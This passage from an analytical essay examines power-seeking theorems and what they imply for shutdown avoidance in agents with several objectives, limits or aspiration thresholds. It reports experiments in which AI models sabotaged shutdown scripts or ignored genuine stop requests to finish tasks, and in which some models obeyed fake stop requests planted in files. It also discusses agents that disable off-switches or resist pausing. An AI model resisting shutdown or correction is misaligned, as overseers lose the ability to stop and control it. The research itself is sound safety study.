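*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* argues that it may be impossible to write an objective that is safe to maximise, because people disagree about values, and even an objective they agreed on might be too complex to compute, or for anyone to check that the agent follows it. The SatisfIA website also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure usually stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The SatisfIA team thinks ordinary satisficing doesn't solve this, because a satisficer still has an objective of which more is better, and nothing stops it from maximising.

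Goodhart's law also applies to an aspiration region, because the region is a measure used as a target. An agent could still meet it in a way that nobody intended. But the law is a stronger argument against aiming for extreme values, and an agent does not need to reach those if moderate values are acceptable.

Turner, however, concludes from the theorem about expected utilities that no clever scheme based on them avoids the tendency to seek power. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent chooses at random, and the derivation for lists of rewards extends it to expected totals on several metrics. An agent that checked only whether each outcome's expected totals fell in the region, then chose with equal probability among those that passed, would have the usual n-to-1 tendency under joint shuffles.

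Besides expected totals, the design by Dima and colleagues uses disordering potential, which depends on how many paths lead onward from a state, and closeness to a default, which depends on what people did there. Neither changes when someone shuffles the metrics, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that uses them. Turner lists a built-in bias towards the smaller set as one way to avoid his results, so his claim is compatible with the case for aspirations. An aspiration doesn't remove the tendency to seek power, but it can leave room for another criterion that removes it.

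Dima and colleagues also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The maze with ten junctions shows that this is plausible for single moves, but it is much less plausible when the agent chooses among whole outcomes, if most of them require it to gain power first.

### When the goal itself requires staying on

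An agent can use safety criteria only to choose among plans that meet its aspiration, and a demanding aspiration may leave no harmless ones. Suppose an agent should complete a task with probability at least 95%. Its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off first, and otherwise it succeeds. If it disables the switch with probability p, it succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1p, so p must be at least one half whatever safety criteria it uses. If the aspiration were 90%, the agent could leave the switch alone.

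The same framework can partly fix this. Dima and colleagues show that a metric can record whether an event happens, so an aspiration can cap the probability of an undesirable one. The user could require that the agent disable its switch at most 1% of the time. The best achievable success rate would then be 90.1%, and it would be clear before the agent acted that the aspiration of 95% was infeasible. This works only if the user thinks of the event in advance and the agent's model represents it correctly.

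A related proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), returns to maximising in a softened form. It describes agents that try to increase the combined power of the people around them. Its analysis of simple situations and an experiment on a small grid suggest that this goal gives agents many desirable incentives. But such an agent might sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed when staying on would increase people's combined power, and the paper leaves open whether that is undesirable. The agent would be resisting shutdown because of the criterion meant to make it safe, so the resistance can be explained without counting the agent's options.

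## How much a count over shuffled objectives says about real agents

Under many of the rules covered so far, most shuffles of an agent's rewards lead it to keep its options open. Developers, however, need to know what the particular agent they are building will do, and Thorstad argues that they can learn very little about this by counting shuffles. His main target is the argument that AI agents will seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity, but several of his objections also apply to claims about shutdown.

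### Agents that care about more than one thing

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

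As in Thorstad's argument about shutdown, Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization when an agent has several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

The result for joint shuffles avoids part of this problem. It covers the agent's whole list of rewards, so it doesn't require inferring what the agent will do from what would serve one of its goals. But it counts only shuffles that move every reward together. Suppose a person can take one honest job or rob any of 999 banks, and each option has one score for money and another for lawfulness. In 999 of every 1,000 joint shuffles, the honest job counts as a crime and one of the robberies counts as lawful. People who worry about bank robbery don't have such values in mind. If only the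 money scores are shuffled and lawfulness stays fixed, a person who puts lawfulness first always takes the job. Thorstad's objection therefore holds for agents whose scruples stay attached to particular outcomes.

How much an agent's scruples about disempowering humans restrain it depends on how it combines its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough that they could lead to catastrophe. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent treats human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it can gain so much on another goal that the gain outweighs the harm. An agent that adds up weighted rewards is open to both. A strict limit prevents swamping, but the agent must still recognise disempowerment as a breach.

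Thorstad also thinks the theorems model agents that are wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. Language models already reproduce many human moral judgements. He accepts that an agent might understand such reasons and not act on them, but thinks anyone who predicts this has to argue for it.

He also objects that people use the theorems to support an argument that needs a different conclusion. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Adding rewards doesn't solve this problem, because the count records which set the agent favours, not how much it would give up to reach it. An agent that prefers the apple to death by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that would give up almost anything to survive.

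### Counting states in Dreamland

The number of options depends on how someone models the environment. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that agents can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that agents tend to enter it.

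The derivation for several rewards has the same implication. Suppose 998 harmless screens replace Pac-Man's death, and the two fruits remain. If each screen has its own value vector, an agent that picks one outcome by its value vector ends up in Dreamland with an average probability of 99.8%. A maximin agent also loses its extra reason to stay on, because it can alternate between states in Dreamland but not in a single terminal state.

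Thorstad poses a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy fix and the threat wouldn't last. If agents would recognise that the dream states are very similar and value them similarly, then the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

Building rewards from features partly addresses this problem. If all 998 screens share one value vector, a maximiser with separate values for the dream, the apple and the cherry enters the dream in a third of the shuffles, just as it chose death in a third. But the same correction can also merge ways of staying on, as it did when the only features were being dead and being alive. So we need to know which outcomes the rewards distinguish before counting them. Adding a reward never reduces the number of distinct outcomes, because two outcomes merge only if they match on every reward.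 The new reward favours staying on if it separates more ways of staying on than ways of being shut down.

### When some shuffles are likelier than others

Thorstad considers two readings of a claim about most shuffles. On the internal reading, the claim describes how a given agent will behave. But an agent acts on the rewards it has, and a maximin agent has no reason to consider the rewards it might have had. On the external reading, the claim is that slightly different designers or training could easily have produced one of the shuffled versions, which needs evidence about designers and training.

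His 2026 paper illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If he adds the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts. Yet having these extra options hardly changes the chance that someone with his upbringing commits a crime.

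Turner and colleagues conceded that shuffles may not be equally likely, but thought the harmless ones may still be hard to find. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs its own argument. In the counting proof, each shuffle that favours the smaller set A has n partners that favour the larger set B. If every partner is at least r times as likely as the shuffle it comes from, the shuffles that favour B are together at least nr times as likely as those that favour A. The tendency therefore survives unequal weights as long as r is above 1/n, which is what the argument would have to establish.

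Suppose there are 999 fruits and one ghost, and a designer who wants Pac-Man to accept death is 1,000 times as likely to specify the intended reward as any particular swap of death with a fruit. The 999 swaps together are then almost as likely as the intended reward. But this assumes that each extra fruit adds to the chance of error. If the designer instead makes a mistake 1% of the time however many fruits there are, the intended reward is about 100,000 times as likely as each swap, and the agent accepts death 99% of the time. Thorstad's example of the old lady supports the second assumption. The dispute is about whether the total chance of error grows with the number of options, and counting shuffles can't settle that.

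With several rewards, the result also depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose death should be best on each of two rewards, and the designer gets each one right half the time. If the errors are independent, at least one reward is right three quarters of the time. An agent whose default is death then accepts death, because nothing can beat it on that reward. With ten such rewards, the figure is 99.9%. But one mistake can affect every reward at once, for instance if the agent's model of the maze confuses death with the apple. The apple then gets death's whole value vector and dominates death, so extra rewards give no extra protection. Joint shuffles are a reasonable model of errors in recognising outcomes, while separate shuffles are a better model of errors in writing rewards.

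Designers choose limits at least as deliberately as rewards, so the result about feasible sets, which shuffles only the main reward, is closer to practice than the result for joint shuffles. But a delivery robot's errands aren't equally likely, and few users have an errand that the robot would do best by being switched off.

### Tarsney's more general account

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the theorems with fewer assumptions. He objects that earlier results assume rewards that add up over time and particular kinds of decision situation. The objection about rewards has less force against Turner and Tadepalli's result for choices based on expected utility, which covers any list of lotteries. Tarsney's agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximise expected utility over final outcomes.

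Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must satisfy three conditions. Shuffling a function's utilities among outcomes doesn't change its probability, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. Shuffled versions of a function still get equal weight, but that weight now explicitly represents not knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney gives no argument that the goals of real agents will be close to random.

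In his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He proves four results about a choice between two situations:

| How the lotteries available in the two situations compare | A random agent chooses the more powerful situation |
|---|---|
| The larger set includes the smaller and more | More often than not |
| The smaller set lies entirely in the interior of the larger | Almost certainly |
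| The larger set includes a relabelled copy of the smaller | At least half the time |
| A relabelled copy lies entirely in the interior of the larger | More often than not |

Survival fits the first row if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery that its destruction would produce. Free information also fits, at least in the sense that it never removes an option, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

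Most real choices gain some possibilities and lose others, so the four rows may not cover them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can settle these cases. His example works with Pac-Man's three outcomes. One door lets him rule out an outcome, and a fair coin decides between the other two. Another door lets him pick an outcome and get it with probability 3/5, while the others have probability 1/5 each. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, the first door has an expected value of 1 and the second 0.8. If only one outcome is worth 1, the first has an expected value of 0.5 and the second 0.6. The better door is the same for every shuffle within an orbit but differs between the two orbits, because an agent that finds most outcomes good wants the power to prevent the worst one, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants the power to promote the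 best.

Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may not predict much. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. It may predict little in a world where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful agents can't hope for near-absolute power.

#### Does his framework need a single utility function?

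The definitions and proofs do assume a single objective, so the following extension to several is derived here. The first row of the table still holds for a maximin agent that can randomise and sticks to the mixture it chooses, provided its rewards come from a distribution that gives every region of possible reward lists some probability. Extra lotteries never lower the agent's best guarantee, and they raise it when all the rewards are close to a utility function that favours one of the new lotteries.

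The second row fails. Suppose Pac-Man serves three people, each of whom gets 10 from a different one of the three outcomes and nothing from the other two. By choosing each outcome a third of the time, he guarantees everyone an expected reward of 3⅓. Even full control over these outcomes couldn't guarantee everyone more, because making one person's outcome more likely makes another's less likely. Small changes to the rewards shift the best mixture only slightly, so cases like this have nonzero probability. An agent that balances opposed interests can therefore have no use for more power over the existing outcomes, although it would still prefer a new outcome that suited all three people.

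An agent that keeps a default unless another option dominates it doesn't even satisfy the first row, since its default may lead to the smaller set. Tarsney's framework therefore requires the agent to rank situations by the best it can do in them, in addition to having a list of rewards.

Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents are averse to seeking power as such. He suggests that under complete ignorance, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the two might cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents with safety limits, because designers add the aversion on purpose.

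### The goals that training produces

Turner himself has reservations about the link between rewards and goals. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli explain that rewards change a network during training but don't guarantee that the trained network will try to obtain reward in new situations. Turner later conceded that a critic had been right to call his focus on optimal policies misguided. He still thought the theorems revealed something about agents' internal utility functions, which are defined over the concepts the agents plan with, but not about the best policies for a reward function.

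This matters even more with several rewards. A developer might train a network on the lower of two scores, and the network might learn a simple habit of heading for the compromise outcome. It might also learn one goal from three signals, or three goals from one. The earlier results about maximin, limits and thresholds apply to the rule a trained agent uses to weigh its goals, which may differ from the rule its developer used to combine the training signals.

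Applying retargetability to training itself avoids the question of what objective the agent has. Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a function from a reward to a probability distribution over trained agents, and so over what those agents do. Training is then retargetable if shuffling the reward redirects the agents it produces from A to B. They prove this for a simple learner that tries the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge, estimates their rewards and settles on the best. The resulting tendency favors B over A by four to one.

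By the argument for lists of rewards, the same tendency holds if the learner records several signals for each move and applies a rule that ignores labels. For this to work, its initial estimates and its exploration must ignore labels too. A larger system trained on several signals would have to meet some demanding conditions:

- Training must explore widely enough for the swapped signals to have an effect. A heavy early penalty on one signal could stop the learner from ever discovering what another signal rewards.
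- Anything that stays fixed during the shuffle must not favour A too strongly. Language models learn from huge amounts of text before any reward arrives, and shuffling the rewards doesn't shuffle that text.
- Each swap must turn the complete set of signals into another set that developers could plausibly use.

No theorem establishes these conditions for current AI systems. Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that better training methods would be more retargetable, because a method is more useful if developers can direct it to more tasks.

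#### A theorem about trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to connect the theorems directly to training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these, each with equal probability. The agent then faces a new state where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state from training.

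Rewards in states the agent never visited don't affect its behaviour in training, so swapping them produces another compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that moves to such a state at once and stays there collects a discounted total of ten times that state's reward, while it collects the reward for shutdown only once. Shutdown is therefore optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large, and the swap makes it suboptimal. If n states allow such a swap, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

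The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which every reward is negative except the zero reward for shutdown, so an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. The paper studies a broader range of agents that shut down even though they could avoid it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new. Trained networks also learn general features that constrain what they do in unfamiliar states. However, a real example from the video game CoinRun supports Krakovna and Kramar. Agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level ignored it when researchers moved it, and ran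 to the end instead.

With several rewards, one that generalises correctly may be enough to block the argument. If an agent has learned to put stop requests first, and still recognises them in the new state, a swap can't move that objective to another outcome. If all its rewards fail to generalise, the agent is back in Krakovna and Kramar's setting. For example, the swap still works for a maximin agent with several positive rewards, since it compares shutdown's lowest reward with the lowest total from the state it can revisit. (This is also a derivation.)

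### Experiments on shutdown

No published experiment appears to have measured shutdown avoidance or option-keeping while varying how an agent combines several objectives, limits or thresholds. Cullen and colleagues came closest, but they trained agents to be neutral about episode length and didn't compare rules for combining rewards. Other recent experiments put ordinary AI models in situations where being stopped would prevent them from finishing a task.

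Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad summarises, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. This change in effect put allowing shutdown at the top of the model's objectives, so the drop fits the results for strict priority, although we can't tell from a prompt what rule the model uses internally.

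*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work. Each of seven models was tested with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across the three sources of sessions, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

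In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the source, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. In all three sources, failures were rarest when the request said that someone had cancelled the task. This suggests that some of the resistance comes from aiming to finish a particular task, although a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

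The same study shows how two safety objectives can conflict. An agent should obey genuine stop requests but ignore fake ones hidden in the files it reads. Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4% of genuine requests in command-line tasks but obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones. Qwen obeyed none of the fakes but failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine requests. Biyani and colleagues found that signatures cut Qwen's failures on genuine requests to 11.7%, so better information can ease a conflict where reweighting the objectives would only trade one kind of error for the other.

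None of these experiments tests the theorems, because nobody shuffled the models' objectives or varied the number of options. To test them directly, researchers could use the three-outcome maze with two rewards and train separate agents for each of the six joint shuffles under each rule. If the trained agents followed the intended rules, their choices should match the counts for the running example, and agents that keep death as a default should die far more often than maximin agents. Adding more fruit would show whether the tendency to survive grows with the number of options, as the theorems predict, or with the number of differences the agents have learned to care about.
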